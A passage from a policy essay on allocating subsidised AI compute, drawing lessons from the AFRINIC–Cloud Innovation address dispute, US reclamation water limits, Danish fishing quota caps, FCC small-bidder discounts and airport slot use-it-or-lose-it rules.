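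Cloud Innovation was then paying AFRINIC about $10,000 a year and leasing addresses for $2 to $3 a year each. Some of its customers were in Africa, but most appeared to be in China. If it had leased every address at $2, it would have earned $12.6 million a year.

AFRINIC began to question this business in June 2020. On 10 March 2021, its chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, alleged in a letter titled *IPv4 Number Resources Allocated to Cloud Innovation Ltd* that the company was using the addresses outside the region and in ways that didn't match the need stated in its application. He demanded details of the services and countries involved, and said AFRINIC might end the contract and reclaim the addresses.

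Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC disagreed about what the company had promised. Cloud Innovation argued that regional limits covered only addresses issued under a policy that took effect in March 2017, after the company had received its addresses. In *AfriNIC audit data*, a post on AFRINIC's policy mailing list, Alston (2025) agrees that older addresses carry no geographic restriction. AFRINIC relied on its bylaws and on a contract that limited use of the addresses to the need the applicant had justified.

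The Internet Governance Project thought AFRINIC might have a case under the contract. But it warned that the registry could use the same clause against almost any member, because network operators change how they use addresses all the time. It also argued that keeping addresses within Africa was futile, since the continent would need far more than AFRINIC had.

Cloud Innovation took the dispute to court in Mauritius. The day after the court lifted a first injunction in July 2021, AFRINIC announced that it was ending the company's membership and would reclaim the addresses after 90 days. Within weeks the court blocked AFRINIC from reclaiming them and froze up to $50 million of its money, because Cloud Innovation was claiming $1.8 billion for damage to its reputation.

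By August 2022, Lu and his associates had filed more than 25 lawsuits, according to AFRINIC (2022). The registry was easy to sue because it is an ordinary Mauritian company without the legal immunity that many international organisations have, as Tanaka (2026) points out.

AFRINIC lost its functioning board in 2022, and a court later appointed a receiver to organise elections. The receiver annulled the June 2025 vote after complaints of fraud, according to *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (ISPA, 2025), an account by South Africa's association of internet providers. The head of ICANN, which coordinates internet names and numbers worldwide, complained that one member's perceived outsized influence had overshadowed the election (Lindqvist, 2025). A registry that lets one member grow very large may later find that member difficult to regulate.

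In July 2025, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. The petition is expected back in court in February 2027, according to CircleID's article, which relies on an unnamed judge. ICANN has joined the case to argue that the addresses are not AFRINIC's assets, so a liquidator cannot distribute them. By November 2026, AFRINIC had a board chair again and was holding policy meetings, but it was still in dispute with Cloud Innovation over whether Cloud Innovation belongs on AFRINIC's register of members (Nkosi, 2026, in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*).

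The courts have not finally decided whether Cloud Innovation broke its contract. More than five years after AFRINIC tried to reclaim the addresses, the company still holds them. In May 2026 a court ordered the company to stop publishing false claims that judges had approved the leasing, according to AFRINIC's *Court Update* (2026).

### Measuring where addresses are in use

AFRINIC's dispute also raises the question of how to check compliance with a location rule. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) reports that staff at one regional registry check applicants before granting addresses, but afterwards investigate only when someone complains.

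They developed a test based on how long a device takes to reply to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal left, the device can be no further away than:

200 km × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

For each address they tested, Beverly and colleagues sent signals from 20 places around the world and used the fastest reply to rule out regions. For example, a device that replies quickly enough to a computer in Tokyo can't be in Africa.

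Of 7,208 blocks of AFRINIC addresses classified in December 2024, about 91% were consistent with both the registry's region and the owner's registered address. About 2% were in use outside both. The true share outside both is probably higher, because the method counts a block as consistent unless the timing rules that out.

Even a correct measurement doesn't prove a violation. AFRINIC's staff reviewed 106 of the inconsistent blocks and found that 77 broke its policies, while 19 had accepted uses, such as satellite links and parts of global networks. They couldn't classify the other 10.

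A newer count suggests that Cloud Innovation accounts for most of the AFRINIC addresses in use outside the region. In October 2026 the data company IPinfo, where Gasser works, detected 461,393 such addresses, of which 375,808 (81%) were in Cloud Innovation's blocks, according to CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa*.

That is only 6% of the company's addresses, but the rest may be idle or may not respond to signals, so the count doesn't show that they are in Africa. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* reports that ARIN, the North American registry, studied routing data in 2021 and concluded that the overwhelming majority of the addresses were not in use in Africa.

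### Four meanings of location for compute

ARIN told Beverly and colleagues about a hosting company that used North American addresses in a Tokyo data centre for a customer in Estonia. Compute can be just as spread out. A location rule for it could refer to any of four things:

| What must be local | How to check it | What the country gains |
|---|---|---|
| The company's registration | Look it up in the company register | A company it can tax and sue |
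| The chips | Inspect the site or time its replies | The power to inspect the chips or cut them off |
| The users | Examine customer and payment records | Compute or AI services for its residents |
| Control of the work | Examine contracts, funding and who chooses the jobs | A say over what the chips do and who profits |

Companies can satisfy requirements for local registration and local hardware in name only. Suppose a government reserves 1,000 subsidised chips for local companies and lets them run commercial services. A hypothetical company, Harbour Compute, registers in the capital with a local lawyer as its director and receives 128 chips in the government's own data centre. An inspector would find both the company in the register and the chips in the data centre.

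However, a foreign AI developer pays Harbour's bills, decides which model runs on the chips and keeps the profits. The developer's customers abroad use 95% of the chips' time, so Harbour fails the tests for users and control. Official figures show 128 chips going to a local company, but local users get the equivalent of about six (5% of 128).

Such arrangements can also hide concentration. If ten companies like Harbour each hold 100 of the 1,000 chips and all work for the same developer, the register lists ten equal holders even though one developer controls every chip.

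Harbour could get around a user test by selling all its capacity to a local reseller whose customers are abroad, or customers abroad could connect through a computer inside the country. The regulator would have to trace sales to the final customer, which means asking for the kind of information that Cloud Innovation refused to give AFRINIC. A simpler rule would reserve a share of chip-hours for residents whom the programme itself has approved.

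The test also doesn't suit every programme. Korea's open call bans commercial services, so the immediate users of its chips are the recipients' own researchers. If a Korean laboratory trains a model on those chips and later sells it abroad, that may be what the government hoped for.

Control depends more on who chooses the jobs and receives the resulting models than on who has invested in the company. Many start-ups have foreign investors and still decide what to build. A programme that excluded every company with foreign investors would lose some of the small companies it wants to help, and it could still admit Harbour, because Harbour's shares may all belong to the local lawyer.

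Programmes could also borrow from *Anderson v. Carkins* and provide that secret agreements to pass on an allocation are unenforceable. A developer would then risk paying for chips that its front holder could keep. This would be a weaker deterrent for compute than for land, because the developer benefits from the chips immediately and may have a copy of any finished model before a dispute begins.

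### When the holder is a company

A residency rule for companies doesn't limit how many allocations the same people can hold, because a company can have an office in every district and its owners can set up another company whenever they need one. The rule only adds the cost of another registration and office. Residency rules did limit how many claims homesteaders could hold, because they had to live on them.

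That cost is small next to the subsidies. In Korea's open call, the subsidy on the maximum of 128 chips (their estimated rent minus the monthly charge) is about 755 million won a month, many times the cost of a small office with one employee. The call gives a bonus point to companies with no sites in the capital region. This is stricter than a rule about registration alone, but a new subsidiary with a single office outside the region would seem to qualify.

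A programme could restore some of the original limit by tying allocations to people. Each application would name full-time researchers who live in the country, and each researcher could count towards only one allocation. US irrigation law once had a similar residency clause for farmers who received federal water.

Organizations could get around this rule too by hiring people just to claim their chips, if the allocation per person were large enough. At 16 chips per researcher, Korea's subsidy would be worth about 94 million won a month for each researcher, far more than a researcher's salary, so such hiring would be profitable. At one chip per researcher, it would be worth 5.9 million won a month, leaving little or nothing after wages. But a limit that low would also prevent a small, capable team from training a large model.

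Requiring chips to be in the country makes caps and use requirements much easier to enforce, but it does less for equality. A government that runs the data centre can stop a holder's jobs itself, whereas AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry, controls only the register and cannot switch off the networks that use its addresses. If private companies own the data centres, the government can still send inspectors and enforce court orders there.

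Reserving compute for local users can widen access in countries that would otherwise have little. But a location rule doesn't stop one local company from taking most of the country's compute. For example, Sarvam, an Indian company, reportedly received almost all of IndiaAI's first chips.

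## Caps on holdings, reserved shares and common control

A cap would have stopped Sarvam from taking almost all of IndiaAI's first chips. A cap set as a share of the total also limits the HHI, the sum of all holders' squared shares.

Suppose no holder may have more than a share c of the total. A holder's squared share is sᵢ × sᵢ, so it can't be larger than c × sᵢ. Adding these up for all holders gives:

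HHI = s₁² + … + sₙ² ≤ c × (s₁ + … + sₙ) = c

Because the shares add up to 1, the HHI can't exceed 0.20 if each holder is capped at 20%. It equals 0.20 only if five holders have 20% each.

Now suppose the five holders are affiliates of one company. The register still shows an HHI of 0.20, but one company controls everything, so the true HHI is 1. If the company controls only three of the five, the true figure is:

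(3 × 0.2)² + 2 × 0.2² = 0.44

If one party can control up to m holders, a cap of c per holder limits that party to m × c rather than c.

A cap on each holder's share limits the combined share of the top five less than it limits the share of the largest holder. Under a 20% cap, five unrelated holders can together hold all the compute. To keep the top five at or below half, the cap would have to be 10% or lower.

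Caps can also be a fixed number of chips, as in Korea's open call. A fixed number becomes a smaller share as the total grows, so the government has to keep raising it or it will start to block useful projects. (The United States formerly capped spectrum holdings, and its short-lived chip export rules of 2025 included caps by country.)

### Farms divided on paper

The Reclamation Act of 1902 funded dams and canals that supplied cheap water to farmers in the western United States. Each landowner could get this water for at most 160 acres, the size of a homestead, and had to live on the land or nearby.

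The federal government enforced neither condition strictly. It ignored the residency clause for much of the century, and farmers could lease their neighbours' land in addition to their own 160 acres. *Water Leaks*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times editorial, describes the acreage limit as widely violated, particularly in California.

Congress dropped the residency clause in 1982 and raised the limit to 960 acres. The new limit counted leased land as well as owned land, and farmers who leased more than that had to pay the full cost of the extra water, according to GAO's *Bureau of Reclamation*. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.)

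In one large Californian water district, the subsidised price of water was $17 an acre-foot and the full price was $42. An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot. A farmer who used three acre-feet on each of 960 acres would save $72,000 a year (960 × 3 × $25). Farming another 960 acres held in someone else's name would save the same amount again, which could cover substantial legal fees.

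Many farmers sold their extra land or paid the full price. Others divided their farms on paper among partnerships, corporations and trusts, each with no more than 960 acres, but kept running them as single farms.

GAO's *Water Subsidies* (1989) traced the problem to the wording of the 1982 Act. The Act's legislative history clearly showed that Congress meant to limit each farm to 960 acres of subsidised land. But the Act applied the limit to a "landholding", and didn't address whether a farmer could operate several landholdings as one farm. The divided farms therefore complied with the law, and the government lost the revenue it would have collected by charging them the full price.

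The best-known case was the Westhaven Trust. J. G. Boswell, California's largest grower, sold 23,000 acres to a trust for 326 of its employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Tighten Rules on Subsidized Water to Farms*. The law counted the land as held by the trust's beneficiaries, about 71 acres each on average. Twenty-four beneficiaries would have been enough to keep each within the 960-acre limit (23,000 / 960 = 23.96).

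The government put the subsidy at more than $1 million a year, or about $3,100 per employee. If the profits reached the employees, the trust spread income from the land. But GAO's *Water Subsidies* (1990) found that, by its criteria, the land still appeared to be one farming operation, so the limit on acres per beneficiary had not divided control of the farm.

People disagreed about how common such arrangements were. Private consultants found 1,400 farms in the West larger than 960 acres. An official said all but 120 complied by paying the higher price for their extra land, but a critic at the Natural Resources Defense Council found that hard to believe.

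GAO advised Congress to apply the limit to farms and farming operations as well as landholdings. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the Interior Department replied that its job was to carry out the law as written. Inspectors would have found every holding within the limit, so stricter inspections would not have helped.

A better definition was also hard to write. GAO's *Water Subsidies* (1991) applied proposed amendments to five large farms that GAO had studied. Under the House of Representatives' bill, three of the five could still have received subsidised water for more than 960 acres. Congress never adopted the broader limit, and the government later only required operators of large farms held through trusts and companies to file reports.

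For compute, the equivalent of a farming operation is a group of chips that one team runs as a unit. Signs of such a group include shared engineers, a shared job queue and a single model being trained across several recipients' chips. Korea's open call already checks for separate staff and tasks, but only to decide whether one company's projects are distinct from each other.

### Denmark's fishing quota

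In 2002 Denmark's parliament decided to let fishers buy and sell quota, the right to catch a share of the national total for a species. It wanted a smaller, more modern and more profitable fleet. It also wanted to keep quota from ending up in too few hands, but never defined "too few".

Denmark's fisheries ministry kept most ownership caps at 10% from 2006 for herring, mackerel and fish caught for industrial use. The national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, reported in *Beretning om kvotekoncentrationen i dansk fiskeri* (2017) that the 16 largest owners in this group had increased their combined share from 53% in April 2012 to 67% in March 2017. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ministry changed its method in 2014.

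Sixteen owners could hold 67% without anyone breaking the 10% cap, because that averages 4.2% each. The cap would have allowed ten owners to hold everything, and the ministry had set no target for deciding when to lower it.

The ministry also changed how it calculated each owner's percentage. In 2009 it merged most of the quotas in the group, so an owner could hold far more than 10% of one species and still be below 10% overall. In 2014 it began to measure holdings against Denmark's final quota, after adjustments and swaps with other countries, instead of the initial quota. If the final quota is larger, the same holding is a smaller percentage. Fishers could also swap quota that counted towards the cap for foreign quota that didn't.

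The total a cap is measured against can matter just as much for compute. If Sarvam kept all its early chips, it held 32% of the chips IndiaAI had assigned but only 12% of those providers had committed. A 20% cap would have allowed this only if measured against committed chips. Assigned chips are probably the better basis, because committed chips do nothing to spread compute until someone can use them. A cap on combined H100-equivalents has the same weakness as the merged fishing quotas, because one holder could take most of the newest chips and still stay under the cap.

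The ministry couldn't enforce even the caps it had because its records were so poor. Fishers traded quota about 10,000 times a year, and the ministry had no proper procedure for checking the paperwork. Several fishers exceeded their caps. The ministry also granted two exemptions to fishers whose holdings appeared too large only because of its own errors. Until 2017, the law let a fishing company keep secret who owned up to a third of it. In 2012 the ministry didn't know who owned nearly 10% of the national quota, about as much as the cap allowed one person to hold.

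Rigsrevisionen also found signs of front holders. The business register listed one fishing company as holding 100% of the equity but none of the votes, which another company held. The shares also served as security from 2014 to 2017, under a pledge that would normally deprive the owner of control. When the auditors pointed this out, the ministry asked the company's lawyer, who said the pledge was a mistake. The ministry did not investigate further. The police closed their investigation in early 2017, partly because the ministry had told them there was no punishable breach of the fishing rules.

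Representatives of small fishers suggested caps for companies and limits on the quota that one person could control through others. The ministry objected that owners could get around a company cap by splitting the company, which is true if the regulator counts each company separately. Iceland had applied its limits to groups of closely connected owners since 1998, but the ministry left this out of its advice to the politicians.

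### Counting loans towards the cap

After the audit, a broad majority in parliament agreed to tighten the rules. The government's bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af fiskeriloven* (2018), proposed to count loans between quota owners towards the lender's cap. Guarantees and security for loans would count too. Officials would no longer have to show that a lender could actually control the borrower, which had been hard to prove. A loan would count even if the lender's influence was purely hypothetical.

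The bill left the exact formula to later rules, but the principle was to count the borrower's quota in proportion to the loan. Suppose a fisher owns 9.5% of the national quota and lends 20 million kroner to another fisher, whose quota is worth 100 million kroner and makes up 5% of the national total. The loan equals a fifth of the borrower's quota by value, so the lender's count goes up by one percentage point:

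9.5% + (20 / 100) × 5% = 10.5%

The lender is now over a 10% cap and has to sell quota or end the loan.

The government expected to ignore small loans. It also expected to exempt banks, because a bank's depositors don't control its borrowers. But if a quota owner guaranteed another fisher's bank loan, the guarantee would still count. Both parties to a loan would have to report it so that officials could compare the reports, and auditors and banks would have to answer questions. Spouses and close relatives would count as separate owners unless they lent each other money.

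An association of fishing companies objected that tighter rules would hold back the industry without stopping front holders, according to a document published by Folketinget. The objection is partly right, because a backer who hides a contract can also hide a loan. But two-sided reporting and access to bank records make a large loan harder to hide than an informal promise.

The new rules took effect on 1 July 2021, nearly four years after the audit. Rigsrevisionen (2021) found that a computer system now lists breaches of the caps every day and a special team checks who owns the companies. Some local quota companies can still get exemptions, but only if none of their owners is over the cap (Rigsrevisionen, 2022). Rigsrevisionen approved of the new controls in both follow-ups but gave no new figures for concentration, so it's unclear whether ownership has spread out.

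A prosecution under the old rules also failed. In December 2021 a district court convicted Henning Kjeldsen, one of Denmark's biggest quota owners, and his partners of using proxies to hold more quota than the caps allowed. Fines ranged from 500,000 to 54 million kroner, according to FiskerForum's *Kjeldsen off the hook*. The High Court then acquitted Kjeldsen and seven other fishers because the rules contained no basis for punishing them, Maritime Danmark's *Storfisker frikendt i Vestre Landsret* reported. Officials could only order an owner to sell, and only ignoring that order was an offence. They had not issued one in this case.

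The prosecution didn't appeal. A court later awarded Kjeldsen's company 7 million kroner in compensation, according to Maritime Danmark's *Dom i sag om millionerstatninger til fiskere*. A compute programme can avoid this outcome if every recipient's agreement states from the start how the programme will count affiliated holdings and what happens if those holdings exceed the cap.

### Reserved shares and discounts

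A cap limits the largest holders but doesn't guarantee anything to the smallest. A reserved share can guarantee them something by setting aside part of the total for a particular group. Denmark, for example, gave extra quota to small coastal fishing vessels from 2005.

A reserved share can also lower the ceiling on the HHI. Suppose a programme caps every holder at 20%, reserves 30% for small companies and limits each of them to 2%. The HHI is then at most:

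0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.146

Without the 2% limit, one or two small companies could take the whole reserve. Even with the limit, a company could take it through front holders. If a company at the 20% cap secretly controls all the small recipients, it has half the total, and the HHI can be as high as 0.34.

Governments that auction an asset can offer small bidders a discount instead. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, did this in an auction from November 2014 to January 2015. Companies with average annual revenue of up to $15 million got 25% off their winning bids. With $75 million to spend, such a company could bid $100 million, a third more than a rival with the same budget and no discount.

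A discount helps a genuinely small company less than a reserved share does, because the company may still have far less money than its rivals. Discounts are worth most to bidders with rich backers. Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, made winning bids totaling $13.3 billion, about 30% of the auction's total. They claimed $3.3 billion in discounts, more than 90% of the auction's discounts.

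Most of the two companies' money came from DISH, a satellite television company with revenue of more than $13 billion a year. DISH owned 85% of the equity in each company but formally left control to the holders of the other 15%. If DISH controlled them in practice, its revenue counted as theirs, and neither qualified for a discount.

In August 2015 the FCC decided that it did. The companies had disclosed their agreements, so the dispute was mainly about what the terms meant in combination:

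- DISH had lent the companies billions of dollars on top of its equity.
- It would manage the building and operation of their networks.
- They needed its consent for a wide range of business decisions.
- They had to use technology compatible with DISH's own.
- The minority owners could make DISH buy them out after five years, when a sale would no longer oblige them to repay the discount. Their debts made this the most realistic way to profit.

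The two companies had also coordinated their bids with DISH during the auction, often offering identical amounts for the same licences. They argued that a large investor needs protection and that FCC officials had accepted similar terms in earlier deals.

A federal appeals court agreed with the FCC in *SNR Wireless v. FCC* (2017) that DISH controlled the companies. But it sent the case back because the FCC hadn't given them fair notice that it might refuse them a chance to renegotiate. The companies then changed their contracts with DISH. In 2020 the FCC decided that DISH still had control, and the same court upheld that decision in *Northstar Wireless v. FCC* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

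The companies never got the discounts. They paid full price for most of their licences and gave up the rest. But the courts took more than seven years to settle who controlled the companies. That is longer than the assumed useful life of AI chips, so if a compute programme waited for a final ruling, the chips could be obsolete by the time it got them back.

In July 2015, shortly before its decision on DISH, the FCC changed its rules for later auctions. It banned most joint bidding and capped the total discount a bidder could receive. For small businesses in the next major auction, the cap was $150 million. Such a cap helps even when the control test fails, because it limits what a backer can gain from each front holder.

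The FCC also began to look at who used the spectrum. If an investor has at least 10% of a company and uses more than a quarter of the capacity of a discounted licence, the investor's revenue counts as the company's. The FCC can apply this rule without deciding who controls the company.

### A common-control test for compute

Each of these cases shows a way to control a holding that an ordinary ownership register would miss. A test of common control for compute would therefore need to cover at least six kinds of tie:

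| Tie | Normal for a small company | Sign of control |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | An investor has a minority stake with votes to match | An investor gets most of the profit, or holds votes attached to someone else's shares |
| Debt | A bank lends on ordinary terms | One backer lends nearly all the money and can demand it back |
| Vetoes | Investors must approve a sale of the company or an issue of new shares | A backer must approve budgets, senior staff or the jobs that run on the chips |
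| Exclusive supply | The company has a cloud contract it can leave | The company may buy from, or sell to, only one party |
| Management contracts | A contractor maintains the servers | A contractor decides which jobs run |
| Output | The recipient keeps its models and has many customers | One outside developer gets the models or uses most of the chip-hours |

Harbour Compute, the imaginary company wholly owned by a local lawyer, passes the equity test. It fails the management and output tests because a foreign developer decides what runs on its chips and the developer's customers use most of the chips' time. It probably fails the debt test as well, since the developer pays its bills.

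Tests for common control should probably give the most weight to who receives the output. A backer can rewrite a loan as a consulting fee or a veto as a duty to consult, but it gains little from a front holder unless it eventually receives compute, a finished model or money. Officials running compute programmes can also observe more than fisheries officials can, because a data centre operator can record whose account starts each job. But these records may not show who ends up with a model trained on the chips, because the model is easy to copy and the contract that hands it over may be secret.

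A single tie between two companies is often harmless. Many start-ups buy all their computing from one cloud company because it is cheap or because switching would be expensive. The arrangement is more concerning when the supplier is also the main lender and receives the resulting model. Regulators therefore need to consider the ties together, as the FCC did, and still reach decisions quickly.

One solution is to use fixed rules for clear cases and an overall review for the rest. A programme could automatically count a recipient's chips towards the cap of anyone who holds most of its votes, decides which jobs run, or both invests in it and uses more than a quarter of its chip-hours. The one-quarter threshold comes from spectrum rules and nobody has tested it for compute, so a regulator should expect to adjust it. Recipients with several weaker ties would go to review, which could have a deadline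 of a few weeks. The programme would keep the chips until the review ended.

The programme also has to decide how much of a recipient's allocation to count. Suppose it has 1,000 chips and a cap of 200. A developer holds 150 itself and has 30% of the equity in each of two start-ups with 100 chips. Proportional counting, as in Denmark's treatment of loans, gives:

150 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 210

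The developer is slightly over the cap. If it actually decides what runs on the start-ups' chips, it controls 350, which proportional counting greatly understates. An allocation should count in full for whoever controls it, and proportionally for investors that have some influence but not control.

These rules can count the same chips towards more than one investor, so the shares may add up to more than 1. That is fine for enforcing a cap, but the HHI calculation must count each chip towards only one holder. Otherwise the index will overstate concentration, and the proof that it can't exceed the cap fails.

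The test also has to cover backers that hold no allocation in their own name. The Danish reform mainly addressed loans between quota owners, but the developer behind Harbour has no allocation of its own. If ten recipients each report their main lender, customer and contractor, a regulator can see whether they all name the same company. Korea could ask about these ties on the existing applicant checklist for its open call.

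Checking the answers takes staff. Denmark's government estimated that its new controls would cost about 6 million kroner a year for staff, plus 5 million a year for computer systems in the first five years. Compute programmes with a few hundred recipients might spend less, because they could check the largest allocations first and ignore those too small to matter.

### When small companies need large investors

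A broad test of common control will treat some independent companies as if they were controlled by their investors. Small AI companies often need money from much richer investors, who usually want some say in how it is spent. The companies best placed to invest include cloud providers and large developers, which are also likely to be closest to a cap.

Such a test can therefore make it harder for the companies it is meant to help to raise money. The Danish government expected fishers near the cap to become more reluctant to do financial business with other fishers. That reluctance may stop a large owner from gaining influence, but it also deprives a young fisher of a potential lender who understands the trade and might lend where a bank would not.

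How much a common-control test harms start-ups depends on what it is used for. Under a 20% cap, an investor that holds 2% of a programme's chips can control nine start-ups with 2% each before it reaches the limit. If the test decides who qualifies for a reserved share, a start-up can be disqualified even if it is the only one the investor controls, because the investor's revenue is far above any threshold for small companies. A programme could use a broad test for its cap and a narrower one for its reserve. It would then have to accept that some large investors would benefit indirectly from the reserve, and limit how much of the reserve each could reach.

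Programmes can also tell companies in advance which terms are safe. For example, they could accept a minority stake with ordinary investor protections, a bank loan with no guarantee from another recipient, and a cloud contract at published prices that the start-up can cancel. A start-up with unusual terms could ask for a ruling before it signs, and renegotiate if the programme rejected them. Northstar and SNR got a chance to renegotiate only after they had won their licences and gone to court.

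A broad test is easier to justify when the allocation is cheap. No company with revenue of $15 million could pay $13.3 billion for spectrum without a very large backer, so the FCC was bound to see deals like DISH's. In Korea's open call, the smallest allocation costs a company 12.8 million won a month at the full rate. A start-up can afford that without giving an investor control over the chips, so the programme can require independence without excluding many of the companies it is meant for.

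## Use requirements

Even a small, independent company may leave its chips idle while others wait for some. Regulators impose use requirements to prevent this. The three main kinds measure different things, so each has its own cheapest way to pass:

| Requirement | What the regulator measures | Cheapest way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build something | Whether a network, mine or data centre exists by a deadline | Build the least that counts, even if few people use it |
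| Use a minimum share | How often the holder used the allocation, out of all the times it could have | Add low-value use until the share is high enough |
| Use it for an approved purpose | What work the holder did | Describe ordinary work in the approved terms |

Spectrum regulators often use the first kind. They usually measure build-out by how many people live within reach of a network's signal, so an operator can pass with a thin network and few customers. US mining law similarly required miners to do a set amount of work on each claim every year.

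If a government requires a company to install 1,000 AI chips by a certain date, the company could comply by installing them and leaving them unused. A minimum utilisation requirement would rule that out, but the company could meet it by running jobs it doesn't need. Korea's open call addresses this with a list of approved purposes and a ban on artificial load, but someone then has to judge what each job was for.

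### The 80% rule for airport slots

At a crowded airport, an airline needs a slot, which is the right to take off or land at a particular time. Under international guidelines, which EU law follows, an airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time keeps it for the same season of the following year. It can renew the slot this way indefinitely. If it falls short, the slot goes into a pool, and in the EU new entrants have priority for half of the pool.

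The rule can give airlines a reason to run flights they would otherwise cancel. Suppose an airline has a slot every Monday at 9 a.m. for a 30-week season. To keep the slot for next year, it has to fly on at least 24 Mondays, but only 22 of the flights would make money. If the two extra flights would lose $20,000 each, the airline can keep the slot by losing $40,000. It makes sense to do so if next year's use of the slot, plus the chance to renew it again, is worth more than that. The airline can fly a small, nearly empty plane on any route.

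*High Density Traffic Airports* (1991), a comment by staff economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why a large airline can often meet a use requirement without adding any flights. The comment addresses a plan to raise the US threshold from 65% of all days to 90% of weekdays.

In their example, an airline has five slots in the same part of the day, over a period with 44 weekdays. It uses one slot on all 44 days and the other four on 39 days each, which is 88.6% of the time. Four of the five slots fail. But across all five, the airline's flights average:

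(44 + 4 × 39) / 5 = 40 days per slot

That is 90.9% of weekdays. The airline can reassign one flight from the busiest slot to each of the others, and all five then meet the use requirement. If five different airlines held one slot each, four would have to add a flight or lose their slot.

The staff found a real case at Chicago's O'Hare airport, where American Airlines had 19 slots around 7 a.m. and 17 of them fell short of the proposed 90% use requirement. American could have made 18 of the 19 comply by rearranging its flights. It would have had to add 28 flights in two months to keep the last one.

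The economists also checked whether large airlines were leaving slots unused to keep rivals out, and found little sign of it in data from May and June 1990. At O'Hare, the most concentrated of the four airports they studied, airlines with a larger share of the slots used them on more days. They found no clear relationship at Washington's National airport or New York's LaGuardia. At Kennedy, large holders did use their slots less, but the economists thought this probably reflected the operating problems of Pan Am and TWA. The study counted only the days each slot was used, so it didn't distinguish half-empty planes from full ones.

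### Incumbents' shares of slots

An 80% threshold frees few slots at the busiest airports because airlines already use nearly all of them. The European Commission's *Annexes 12-21 to the Impact Assessment* (2012) put average use at 96.3% at London Heathrow, 95.9% at Paris Orly and 91.6% at London Gatwick. It also has figures from between 2005 and 2010 on how airlines got their slots:

| Airport | Slots kept from the previous year | New entrants' share of the pool | New entrants' share of all slots |
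|---|---|---|---|
| London Heathrow | 99.1% | 48.4% | 0.4% |
| Frankfurt | 91.6% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Paris Charles de Gaulle | 89.7% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| London Gatwick | 88.5% | 18.2% | 2.1% |

Heathrow's figure for kept slots includes slots that airlines bought from one another. New entrants received almost exactly half of the pool, the share the rule reserved for them, but the pool was less than 1% of all slots. At 0.4% of Heathrow's slots a year, they would need 25 years to gain 10%, even if no new entrant ever left.

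The slots in the pool also tend to be the least attractive ones. The Brazilian airline TAM used the new-entrant rule to start flying to Heathrow in 2006, in competition with British Airways. When it added a service from Rio de Janeiro in 2010, its flights had to leave Brazil around midnight because the available slots were for arrivals after 1 p.m. A compute programme that reissued only what holders failed to use might likewise have little to offer newcomers except its oldest chips.

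New entrants can struggle even after they get slots. Of the slots that became available at Orly between 2002 and 2010, 29% went to airlines that later stopped operating and 14% went to easyJet, Air France's main challenger. Other airlines outside Air France's group got enough slots for an average of 2.2 flights a day each. Air France and its subsidiaries still had 52% of Orly's slots in 2010.

The United States had a similar experience. In 1986, its aviation regulator took about 5% of airport slots from incumbents and gave them to newer airlines by lottery. Federal Trade Commission staff reported that by 1991 almost all the winners had merged with other airlines or gone bankrupt.

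An airline with only 6% of an airport's slots may be too big to qualify as a new entrant, even if the dominant airline has more than half, according to ACI Europe, which represents airports. An entrant can therefore use the slots reserved for new entrants to start a service but not to become a serious rival.

Some incumbents did lose slots. Between 2007 and 2010, 39% of Gatwick's slots moved to a different airline. But the European Commission attributes this mainly to British Airways cutting its flights and selling GB Airways, along with its slots, to easyJet, to American airlines moving to Heathrow, and to the growth of low-cost carriers. At Düsseldorf 28% of slots changed hands, mostly because Air Berlin took over another airline. At Heathrow the figure was 6.6%. British Airways had 41% of the slots there in 2010, and the Commission forecast that it would have 43% by 2025 under the existing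 rules.

These figures end in 2010 and can't separate the effect of the 80% rule from everything else that happened to airlines, but they show no sign that the rule reduced incumbents' shares. At Heathrow, the pool was so small that the rule could hardly have reduced them.

### When regulators relax the rule

A strict use requirement causes waste when demand collapses, because airlines may fly empty planes to keep their slots. The EU suspended its rule after the attacks of September 2001, and again when the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020. It later brought the rule back at lower thresholds.

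Suspending the rule also has a drawback, since incumbents keep slots they don't use while new airlines that could use them are shut out. ACI Europe warned that the long pandemic waivers could let incumbents consolidate their holdings. In 2021 the EU widened its definition of a new entrant, partly in response to this risk.

The EU and the UK offered airlines different relief during the 2026 fuel crisis. The EU kept its slot requirement (The Irish Times, *EU tells airlines to pay passengers for fuel-linked cancellations*, 2026). Airlines could request case-by-case exemptions if they couldn't get fuel, but not because it had become expensive (Travel Extra, *Europe's airports welcome Commission guidance on airport slot rules*).

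The UK twice let airlines hand back up to 5% of their airport slots, but airlines used little of this allowance. *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026), a count by ACL, the company that coordinates British slots, covers nine airports with a total of 970,278 slots. Airlines could have returned 48,431 slots each time, but returned 5,276 in the first round and 2,288 in the second, or 0.54% and 0.24% of the total.

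If airlines had been running many flights just to protect their slots, they would probably have used more of this relief. The low figures suggest that the 80% rule, which already let airlines skip a fifth of their flights without losing slots, had little influence on their schedules that summer.

Incumbents also have an interest in keeping the threshold low. *Optimal Use-it-or-lose-it Rules for Airport Slot Management* (Czerny, 2018) models an incumbent that has an airport to itself in one period and faces a new rival in the next. The incumbent keeps its slots if it uses enough of them in the first period, and it prefers a lower threshold than would be best for society. A compute regulator should therefore be wary of basing its threshold on what the largest holders say they can manage.

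The EU's approach seems the better one to copy for compute. Under it, a power cut or late equipment delivery would excuse a recipient from the use requirement, but a fall in the price of its product would not.

### EchoStar's spectrum

EchoStar came under pressure for not using its spectrum enough. Before that, its subsidiary DISH had to pay full price for the spectrum it tried to buy through two small companies.

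When T-Mobile merged with Sprint in 2020, the US Justice Department wanted another company to replace Sprint as a competitor. DISH bought Sprint's prepaid phone business and some spectrum, and took on a duty to build and run a nationwide 5G network.

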